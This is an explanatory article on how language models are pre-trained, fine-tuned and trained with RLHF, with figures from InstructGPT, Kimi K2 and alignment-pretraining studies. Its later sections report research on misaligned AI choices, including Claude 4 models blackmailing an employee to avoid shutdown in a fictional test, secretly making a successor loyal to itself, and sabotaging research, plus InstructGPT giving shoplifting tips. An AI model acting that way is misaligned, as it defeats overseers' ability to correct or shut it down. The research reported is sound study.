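# Pre-training, Supervised Fine-Tuning and RLHF: What Each Stage Adds and Which Organisation Supplies It

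## The three stages, followed through one model

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that produces text one piece at a time, and its developers train it in stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the base model on example responses, so that it answers a request instead of continuing it. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to give answers that score well. When the scores come from people comparing one response with another, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers call all training after the base model post-training.

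One company can carry out all three stages itself, or one organisation can publish a base model and leave others to turn it into a product. Explaining what each stage adds therefore also involves identifying who contributed it.

### Weights, checkpoints and what "open" covers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. Software picks one, appends it and runs the computation again. The computation is mostly multiplication and addition, and the numbers in it that training adjusts are called weights, or parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with a target, works out which way to move each weight to bring the two closer, and moves all the weights slightly.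 It repeats this many times.

What the model has learned is stored in its weights, which can be saved in a file called a checkpoint. Each stage loads a checkpoint, changes the weights and saves a new one, normally of the same size and shape. Different organisations can therefore do different stages, because a developer who has the file can continue from where another stopped without seeing the text used in the earlier training.

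The developer decides whether anyone else gets the file. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access through an API, an interface that lets customers send text and receive text back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. For the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), staff downloaded the base and post-trained versions of Ministral 3 8B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2025, and ran both on a home graphics card.

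People often call such models "open-source", though the term properly means that the training data and training code are released too. With the weights alone, a downstream developer can run the model and train it further, but cannot inspect the training data or repeat the training. The policy debate is mostly about the weights. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, for instance, proposes releasing them in tiers, according to demonstrated safety.

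### Capability and alignment

Capability is what a model can do at its best, with a careful prompt or several attempts. Alignment is how closely its ordinary behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. A model can easily be capable without being aligned. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example in which OpenAI staff asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced more requests of the same kind, starting with one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. InstructGPT, a newer model, began by explaining that people went to the moon. GPT-3 could explain things if the user put the request inside the right sort of text, but it didn't treat a request on its own as something to answer.

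Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI built InstructGPT. They wanted models that act in accordance with the user's intentions, and they split this into being helpful, honest and harmless. Measuring those three took some compromise:

- For helpfulness they used the ratings of hired labellers, who had not written the prompts and had to guess what the customer was after.
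- Honesty would require comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, which nobody could read off the weights, so they measured whether the statements were true.
- They stopped asking labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful", because the answer depended too much on how somebody would later use it. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the text denigrates a protected class.

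In the results below, "aligned" means aligned to the stated preferences of particular labellers and researchers. Ouyang and colleagues say this themselves, and they do not claim to have aligned the model to human values at large.

### How OpenAI built InstructGPT

OpenAI ran every stage, but a good part of the material came from outside the company. Customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions because it didn't follow them, so OpenAI had few real instructions to train on. The company had contractors write prompts, trained a first model on contractors' demonstrations and put that model on the API in early 2021. Customers then typed instructions into it, and these made up most of the later data. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors in all through Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

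| Step | Training prompts | What people supplied | Compute, 175-billion model (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (GPT-3) | none | the text itself | 3,640 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | a written response to each prompt | 4.9 |
| Reward model | 33,207 | a ranking of 4 to 9 responses per prompt | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | prompts only | 60 |

For supervised fine-tuning, labellers wrote the responses they thought the model should give, as well as 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts. Their responses were short, with a median of 18 tokens on contractors' prompts and 39 on customers'. The model was overfitting after one pass through this set by the usual measure, the loss on held-out examples. But human ratings of its answers kept improving, so the researchers continued for 16 passes. The set is tiny by present standards. Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of a course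 on post-training, gives about a million prompts as a typical budget for this stage.

Next, labellers ranked responses rather than writing them. They ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate language model with 6 billion parameters that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that a labeller would probably prefer. They also tried a reward model with 175 billion parameters, but its training could be unstable.

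Reinforcement learning needed no new human judgements. The model wrote a response to a customer's prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. This ran for 256,000 rounds, or roughly eight per prompt. The starting point was a separate checkpoint from the SFT model described above, trained with two passes over the demonstrations instead of 16 and with some pre-training text mixed in.

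*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) still treats this sequence as canonical, though developers have since repeated, split and merged its steps. OpenAI itself departed from it almost at once. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI said the InstructGPT models on its API used the same human data with a "similar but slightly different" training method. It later described that method as supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had given top marks. The results below are for the research models.

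### One prompt at three checkpoints

Suppose somebody types "Why does bread go stale?" The answers here are an invented illustration of what each kind of model would typically produce.

- Base model: "Why does cake dry out? Can you freeze a loaf twice? Our readers answer your kitchen questions. Filed under Baking, 14 comments."
- SFT model: "Bread goes stale because its starch slowly crystallises after baking, which makes it firm."
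- RLHF model: "Mostly because of the starch. As a loaf cools and sits, the starch molecules settle back into crystals and the crumb turns firm, even if the bread is well wrapped. A fridge speeds this up and a freezer nearly stops it. If your loaf is already stale, a few minutes in a hot oven will soften it for a while."

Real base models behave like this. University of New Mexico staff recorded that the base version of Ministral, when asked to list three causes of the First World War, produced text resembling a homework-help site, with user names, ID numbers and timestamps from 2013. GPT-3 was given a prompt that defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using the word. It wrote three more definitions, all dubious, and followed each with the same request. InstructGPT answered the same prompt with a sentence about a woman who stumbles on the right job in a new city.

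The difference between the SFT and RLHF models is harder to see, because both answer questions. The RLHF model has learned what raters reward, including their quirks. When the researchers asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that they caused this by instructing labellers to reward humility about what the model knows.

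### What the labellers preferred

In the main test, labellers compared outputs from different models on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, and 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3's prompt began with a few worked examples. They preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model about 73% of the time. This is the paper's closest measure of what reinforcement learning added by itself, but it is inexact because the reinforcement learning started from a separate checkpoint.

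The 71% matters most for telling capability from alignment, because the worked examples were meant to draw out what GPT-3 could already do. The search for good examples was limited. Two of the researchers competed for an hour each to find them, and the paper's comparison uses the winner's. More effort might have narrowed the gap further, but a customer who has to put in that effort is still worse off than one who can just ask.

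In the most quoted result, labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. The small model was better at attempting the task customers had set, which was what they wanted first, but it was not more capable. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 56% and GPT-3 scored 79%, both with examples in the prompt. It was also far behind on French-to-English translation.

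InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, on tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summaries. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when told to be offensive it was clearly more toxic. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. These results fit a model that has learned to follow instructions, whatever they are. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT offered tips, including switching bar codes and bribing an employee. The researchers had told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

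Precision is also limited because two training labellers comparing the same pair of outputs agreed only about 73% of the time. New labellers, who had contributed no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original ones, so the model had not merely learned the preferences of the original 40 people. But the new labellers came from the same two suppliers and were far from a representative sample of the public.

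### What the training cost in ability

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made the model worse at several standard benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", and they worried about it for a practical reason: if aligned models are less able, people will have a motive to use unaligned ones. Their remedy was to keep some pre-training going. During reinforcement learning they mixed in passages from GPT-3's original training text, eight for every round, and trained the model to predict them as before. "InstructGPT" normally means the version with this mixture. These are the scores of five of their models, where higher is better:

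| Benchmark | GPT-3, 175B | SFT, 175B | RLHF without the mixture, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| DROP, without examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 27.7 |
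| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.9 |

The mixture recovers most of the loss when the prompt contains examples, and on HellaSwag the model trained with it beats GPT-3. On DROP without examples, most of the loss is already present in the SFT model, and the mixture recovers very little of it. Labellers liked the models with and without the mixture about equally, so a developer who looked only at preference ratings would have missed the loss.

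As an alternative, the researchers tried a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting point. Even at 100 times the default strength, it failed to restore the scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. They concluded that the pre-training text itself had restored the scores. OpenAI could use this remedy because it had GPT-3's training data. A developer who downloads an open-weight model without its data would have to find substitute text and hope it is close enough.

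### What it cost in compute

Ouyang and colleagues give compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion operations a second for a day. GPT-3's pre-training took 3,640 of these, supervised fine-tuning 4.9 and reinforcement learning 60. Post-training was therefore about 1.75% of the total, and reinforcement learning made up more than nine tenths of that. These figures leave out the labellers' time and the training of the reward model, though a single pass over 33,207 prompts with a 6-billion-parameter model can't have added much compute. The researchers say that mixing in pre-training text doubled the training time, so without that text post-training's share would probably have been about 1%.

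OpenAI drew a broad conclusion from this ratio: post-training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had, since so little compute and data cannot teach much that is new. Some of the behaviour fits. Well over 90% of the post-training data was in English, and yet InstructGPT, asked in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, wrote one in French. GPT-3 had responded with more story prompts. The French must have come almost entirely from pre-training, and the habit of doing as asked carried over from English. (It carried over imperfectly. The same request in Swedish got a story mostly in English.)

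Still, a small compute budget makes new learning unlikely but doesn't rule it out, and the budget has changed since 2022. The second International AI Safety Report, in a passage that *AI Safety* (2026) reproduces, attributes a growing part of recent capability gains to techniques that developers apply after initial training. The 1.75% figure describes one model from 2022, so extending the "unlocking" account to later models requires better evidence.

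## Pre-training: what the base model already knows and how it tends to behave

If post-training mostly draws out abilities a model already has, those abilities must come from pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token trillions of times.

### Next-token prediction and its loss

At each position in a training passage, the training algorithm looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. Averaging over a text of T tokens gives the cross-entropy loss:

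L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose the text is "The loaf went stale." and the model has read the first two words. These are invented probabilities for the rest:

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|
| went | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| stale | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.693 |

The average is 3.912 / 3, or about 1.30. If adjusting the weights raises the probability of "stale" to 0.80, the average falls to 1.07.

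An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens has a loss of 11.5. For comparison, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a loss of 1.5 as a reference point when it compared designs for its Kimi K2 model, as it explains in *Kimi K2* (2025). A loss of 1.5 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 22%. (Losses are only comparable between models that cut text into the same tokens.)

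The model learns facts and skills from unlabelled text because they lower its prediction loss. Predicting the word after "The capital of Mongolia is" requires knowing a fact, and predicting the last line of a worked sum requires some arithmetic. Similarly, predicting what a computer in a novel does when the crew tries to switch it off requires an expectation about how AI systems behave.

Models learn facts more easily when the training text states them in several wordings. Moonshot tested this by training an early K2 checkpoint on encyclopaedia text and measuring its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. After ten passes over the original text, the model answered 23.8% correctly. Accuracy was 27.4% after ten passes over a single rewrite by another model, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewrites. Moonshot used this kind of rewriting for K2's knowledge and mathematics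 data, so K2 learned partly from text written by another model.

### Estimating training compute

A standard estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more.

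For many recent models, N is much smaller than the full parameter count. Kimi K2, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. It has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token, because it activates just 8 of its 384 "experts". Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens.

According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot built K2's successor by taking a checkpoint from near the end of K2's pre-training and training it on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, then on 500 billion and 200 billion tokens with longer inputs.

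| Training run | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 pre-training | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 2.98 × 10²⁴ |
| K2.5, text and images | 32 billion | 15 trillion | 2.88 × 10²⁴ |
| K2.5, longer inputs | 32 billion | 0.7 trillion | 0.13 × 10²⁴ |
| K2.5 in total | 32 billion | 31.2 trillion | 5.99 × 10²⁴ |

The total is accurate to about one significant figure, because the starting checkpoint had not quite finished K2's run and the formula leaves out the image encoder and the extra computation for long inputs. The table also leaves out 460 billion tokens that K2 processed in its closing phases, which would add about 3% to K2's figure if the 15.5 trillion doesn't already include them. Using all 1.04 trillion parameters as N would cause a larger error. K2's estimate would be 9.7 × 10²⁵, more than thirty times too high, which matters because some laws set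 thresholds in these units.

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. K2 therefore took nearly ten times as much computation, and K2.5 about nineteen times as much.

K2.5 is also a small example of how much a base model can learn before fine-tuning. Moonshot wanted the model to use software tools to work on images, for instance to count objects, and fine-tuning it on text examples alone was enough. In preliminary experiments, adding image examples at this stage gave much worse results. Moonshot's explanation is that pre-training on text and images together had already linked the two, though it also suspects that its image examples weren't very good.

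### Mid-training

Developers rarely use the same mixture of text throughout pre-training. Near the end they switch to better text and make smaller adjustments to the weights, a phase many now call mid-training. The term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, and the field has no agreed definition of it (*OctoThinker*, 2025).

*ReMiT* (2026) associates mid-training with two changes. The data shifts from general web text towards code, science and worked reasoning, and the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, falls quickly to near zero. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, also include training on longer documents, which lets the model handle longer inputs.

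The phase is short compared with what comes before it. The table adds two other families of open models, *Olmo 3* (2025) from the Allen Institute for AI and *K2-Horizon* (2026), which is unrelated to Moonshot's K2.

| Model | Main pre-training | Late phases | Late phases as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | up to 5.9 trillion tokens | 100 billion, then 50 or 100 billion of long documents | about 3% |
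| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 400 billion, then 60 billion of longer inputs | about 3% |
| Kimi K2.5 (after K2) | 15 trillion | 500 billion, then 200 billion | about 4% |
| K2-Horizon, 0.9 billion parameters | 5.03 trillion | about 600 billion | about 11% |

Whether this is a separate stage is partly a matter of naming. Moonshot described K2's late phases as the end of pre-training, but seven months later it called the corresponding phase of K2.5 mid-training. The loss function doesn't change, and the result is still a base model. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless argues that it is a distinct stage, because developers use it to improve chosen abilities, such as mathematics and coding, while preserving general ones.

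The boundary between pre-training and post-training is also blurred. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines mid-training as any phase between the two and notes that its data often includes text formatted as instructions. A recent base model may therefore have been trained to answer questions before supervised fine-tuning begins, which makes it harder to measure what fine-tuning adds.

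Separating the two is also practical because a developer can rerun mid-training from a saved checkpoint for a small fraction of the cost of the whole run. This makes mid-training a convenient stage for experiments, including those on alignment.

### The alignment prior

A base model may have behavioural leanings as well as abilities, even before post-training. The web contains a great deal of writing about AI, much of it about AI that deceives people or resists shutdown. A model trained to predict such text might, when told that it is an AI assistant, predict that the assistant behaves badly, and then produce that behaviour. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

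Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when prompted to act as a particular character. To test whether training text shapes this prior, they trained models from scratch that differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

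Each model had 6.9 billion parameters. It trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data, which included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions so that the model would know the format of the test. There were four versions:

- The unfiltered model read the text as it was. The researchers took its pre-training checkpoint from an earlier project on removing dangerous knowledge from training data.
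- For the filtered model, they removed documents that a blocklist matched to AI or to sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. This took out 9.3% of the pre-training data, and they filled the gap by repeating other documents.
- The misalignment model read the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems choose the harmful option.
- The alignment model read the unfiltered text plus the same proportion of documents in which AI systems choose well.

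Other language models wrote the synthetic documents as news stories, research papers, science fiction and so on.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The misaligned option always has some practical appeal, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published material on AI safety. The researchers put each question in eight formats, with the answers in both orders, so that a habit of picking option A wouldn't be mistaken for a preference between the two actions.

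For 2,671 questions, drawn from articles and similar sources, the researchers had generated matching synthetic documents, around 2,800 of each kind per question. For the other 1,503, drawn from textbooks, they had generated none. This is how often each base model chose the misaligned action:

| Base model | Article questions (matching documents exist) | Textbook questions (no matching documents) |
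|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions matters more than the fall from 45% to 9% on the article questions, because the model had read no stories that matched the textbook questions. It had read thousands about nearly the same dilemmas as the article questions, so it could simply have learned the endings. The harmful documents had a modest effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions.

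Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that their alignment documents often show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about AI in such situations. Developers can also add 1% to a training set more easily than they can filter the rest.

### What remained after post-training

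These results are for base models, which few people use directly, so the researchers put all four through the same post-training. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trained the models directly on 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. Both datasets included safety examples.

With a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time after post-training, against 9% for the alignment model. Both models had the same post-training, which narrowed the gap between them from 36 percentage points to 25.

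Part of the reason may be that the safety examples covered misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues blame this mismatch for the fact that, in several settings, the models with added alignment documents got slightly worse during post-training. A company that aimed its fine-tuning at preventing deception would presumably leave less of the prior visible.

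Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model, with or without the system prompt. This shouldn't happen if the model simply imitates the documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour represents it more clearly, which gives later training something definite to suppress. They didn't test this explanation. Some models that received the harmful documents only late in training stayed worse after post-training, which complicates it.

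### Adding the documents late

In another set of runs, the researchers added the documents only in mid-training, the last 9% of base-model training. They also continued training finished base models on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. Both variants used about 500 million synthetic tokens, less than a tenth as many as the full-length version.

In base models, documents added late in pre-training changed behaviour more than documents spread over the whole run. After post-training, the model that saw alignment documents throughout the run made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that saw them only in the final billion tokens. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't require a new pre-training run. An organisation that has downloaded someone else's base model could try the method, as long as it can afford the necessary post-training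 afterwards.

Average scores on seven standard capability benchmarks fell from 49% for the unfiltered model to 45% for the full-length alignment model and 47% for the two late variants. The full-length model lost 11 points on each of two reasoning tests. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

### How far to trust the result

The models tested had 6.9 billion parameters, were far less capable than frontier models, and couldn't carry out long tasks with tools. In the test, they chose which of two written options an AI assistant would take, which is quite different from acting with email access and a goal. The textbook questions had no matching documents, but the same model wrote them in the same format and about the same family of risks as the other questions. The results on them therefore show real transfer, but only to closely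 related questions.

The post-training also left out reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which is now a large part of how companies train reasoning models. The alignment documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found

OpenAI followed up the study in March 2026 with *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* and got a weaker result. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's follow-up the effects tended to disappear during reasoning post-training, and there was no clear improvement on more realistic tests. However, behaviour in chat improved, especially early in reinforcement learning, as did scores on some agentic tests that the documents had specifically targeted.

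OpenAI's experiments had a similar result. In most settings, documents about misaligned AI helped about as much as documents about well-behaved AI. This makes the first case less likely to be a fluke of one small model. It also suggests that much of the benefit comes from teaching the model about these situations, whether the AI in the documents behaves well or badly.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, examines why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. In the test, the model works as an agent, learns that an employee is about to shut it down, and finds evidence of that employee's affair in the company's email. The researchers concluded that post-training had mostly failed to cover such situations, rather than accidentally rewarding blackmail. Nearly all the safety training was ordinary chat without tools, and in an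 unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about AI in dramatic stories. In a related test, about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They then trained base models on stories about admirable AI and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. None of the stories targeted the blackmail test. With a large, well-made set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the advantage also lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. But it changed much else in its training over the same period, so it is unclear from those models how much the documents contributed.

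Fine-tuning on conversations was a more efficient remedy than the documents. With only 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma, Kutasov and colleagues cut Sonnet 4's average misalignment on three such tests from 22% to about 1%. Post-training can evidently override a bad prior when its examples teach the right thing. Training on documents also combines well with fine-tuning. In experiments on what it calls model spec midtraining, Anthropic trained a model on 41 million tokens about its intended principles before alignment fine-tuning. This beat fine-tuning alone with every fine-tuning set it tried, from 1,250 examples to 80,000.

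### When later training disagrees

Baines and colleagues tested the limits of the effect. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by a charter of fairness rules or by lowest cost. One of their base models, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters, far more than the models in the original study. They trained it on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest cost led to the same crew, so only the documents could determine which motive the model adopted. When the charter and the lowest cost later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

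They then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher picks the cheaper crew against the charter. The rate fell from 90% to 13%. In conversation, the model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its principles would not have noticed the change.

The effect also depended on the later training method. In a smaller model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when supervised fine-tuning came next, but by only 8 when reinforcement learning without written reasoning did. The documents' effect extended only partly to rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. GLM-4.5-Air followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents.

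The setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once. They also acknowledge that companies may have better methods than the public ones they copied. Still, real post-training sets are large and messy, and 2% of contrary examples doesn't seem unrealistic.

Most of these findings make sense if the prior mainly governs behaviour that later training leaves open. Tice and colleagues' fine-tuning said little about deception or power-seeking, so the model's behaviour still reflected the prior. The reinforcement learning in Anthropic's persistence test aimed at harmlessness, which favoured the same behaviour as the documents. In the trading world, a few examples that opposed the prior were enough to override it. OpenAI's result is harder to explain this way, because reasoning training seems to have eroded the effect without deliberately opposing it.

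These results suggest that base models are not neutral. The unfiltered and filtered models differed by 14 points on the article questions before anyone had tried to align either. A company that builds on another organisation's base model inherits such leanings along with the model's abilities, usually without access to the text that produced them.

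## Supervised fine-tuning: learning to answer, and whether it teaches anything new

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a base model to answer requests by training it on example responses. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how much else the model learns from these examples.

### The chat template and the loss

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, so the developer first has to convert each conversation into one, using a short script called the chat template. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter explains that the template wraps each message in special tokens that mark its start, its source (system prompt, user or assistant) and its end. When somebody uses the finished model, the software wraps their message in the same way and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model is still continuing text, but now the continuation is an answer, which ends when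 the model produces the end-of-turn marker.

The loss is the cross-entropy from pre-training with one change. The algorithm usually counts only the tokens of the response:

L = −(1/M) × Σ mₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here mₜ is 1 for a response token and 0 for any other, and M is the number of response tokens. This masking is the default for paired prompts and responses in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a widely used training tool.

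Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale?" and the example response is "Starch crystallises." These are invented probabilities, taking each word as one token:

| Response token | Probability the model gave it | Loss (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|
| Starch | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| crystallises | 0.30 | 1.204 |
| . | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| (end-of-turn marker) | 0.20 | 1.609 |

The average is 6.320 / 4, or 1.58. If training raises the probability of the end-of-turn marker to 0.90, the average falls to 1.20. Stopping is one of the first things the model has to learn. In an exercise in The RLHF Book, readers fine-tune a small OLMo 2 base model on human-written examples. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives short answers and stops.

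The model still reads the question, but it isn't trained to write one. If the algorithm also counted the six tokens of the question about bread, they would supply 60% of the terms in the loss. Real prompts can be much longer than their answers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the example of a 1,000-token prompt with a 50-token response, where the prompt would supply about 95% of the terms.

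Supervised fine-tuning also changes the weights in smaller steps than pre-training does. OLMo 2's peak learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pre-training and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in supervised fine-tuning, thirty times smaller.

### Where the examples come from

OpenAI paid contractors to write InstructGPT's demonstrations. Soon after ChatGPT's release, human-written sets of as few as 10,000 examples gave the best public results, according to the RLHF Book, but large sets written by other models now work better on most tasks. A model generated the examples in Alpaca, for instance. Many datasets combine human and model writing. In WildChat, real users wrote the prompts and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. The model that writes the answers often belongs to another company.

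Developers usually keep these examples private, but publishing a model's weights can reveal some of them. Developers generally introduce chat markers only in post-training, so Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted OLMo 2 with little more than the marker that opens a user's turn. The model then made up a question and answered it. Some of the results were nearly identical to examples among the 939,000 in its fine-tuning set, including a multiple-choice problem that had the same wording but a few different numbers. Anyone who trains on such a model's outputs is therefore partly training on its original examples.

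### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested how few examples fine-tuning needs. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from web forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Crowd workers compared the answers of the resulting model, also called LIMA, with those of other models on 300 new prompts. The workers rated LIMA's answer as good or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 Alpaca examples.

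Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain this. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, the model answers a wide range of requests about as well as models with far more post-training.
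2. A thousand examples are too few to teach the knowledge and skills in those answers.
3. So the knowledge and skills came from pre-training, and the examples taught the model how to present them.

The second premise is plausible for facts, since the whole training set was about 750,000 tokens. There is some evidence that it holds for skills too. LIMA could hold a coherent conversation over several turns even though none of its training examples was a dialogue, and adding 30 dialogues made it much better at this. In tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers improved its responses, while adding more examples of the same kind barely helped.

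The first premise is weaker. If the responses were as good or better in 43% of cases, GPT-4's were better in the other 57%. The comparison also measured which chat responses people liked, and people can like a response that is wrong.

### The objections

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed how large this second problem can be. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school maths problems (the GSM8K benchmark) or questions that take several steps of reasoning. They measured accuracy and also had GPT-4o choose between the models' answers.

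| | Trained on LIMA's examples | Trained on task examples |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, accuracy | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Maths, answer preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions, accuracy | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions, answer preferred by GPT-4o | 20% | 57% |

In maths, GPT-4o overwhelmingly chose the chattier model's answers, even though far more of them were wrong. Preference ratings like LIMA's therefore can't show that a model is as capable as competing models.

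Their second objection is that performance keeps improving well past 1,000 examples. Across Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models, accuracy P grew with the number of examples D as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), up to the largest sets they tried. Formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling. They concluded that fine-tuning improves reasoning as well as style.

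Third, they taught a model 100 news events from after its training data ended, and found that a model already fine-tuned on multi-step questions made better use of the new facts. This refutes the hypothesis as they state it, that a model learns its knowledge *entirely* in pre-training, but Zhou and colleagues had written "almost entirely".

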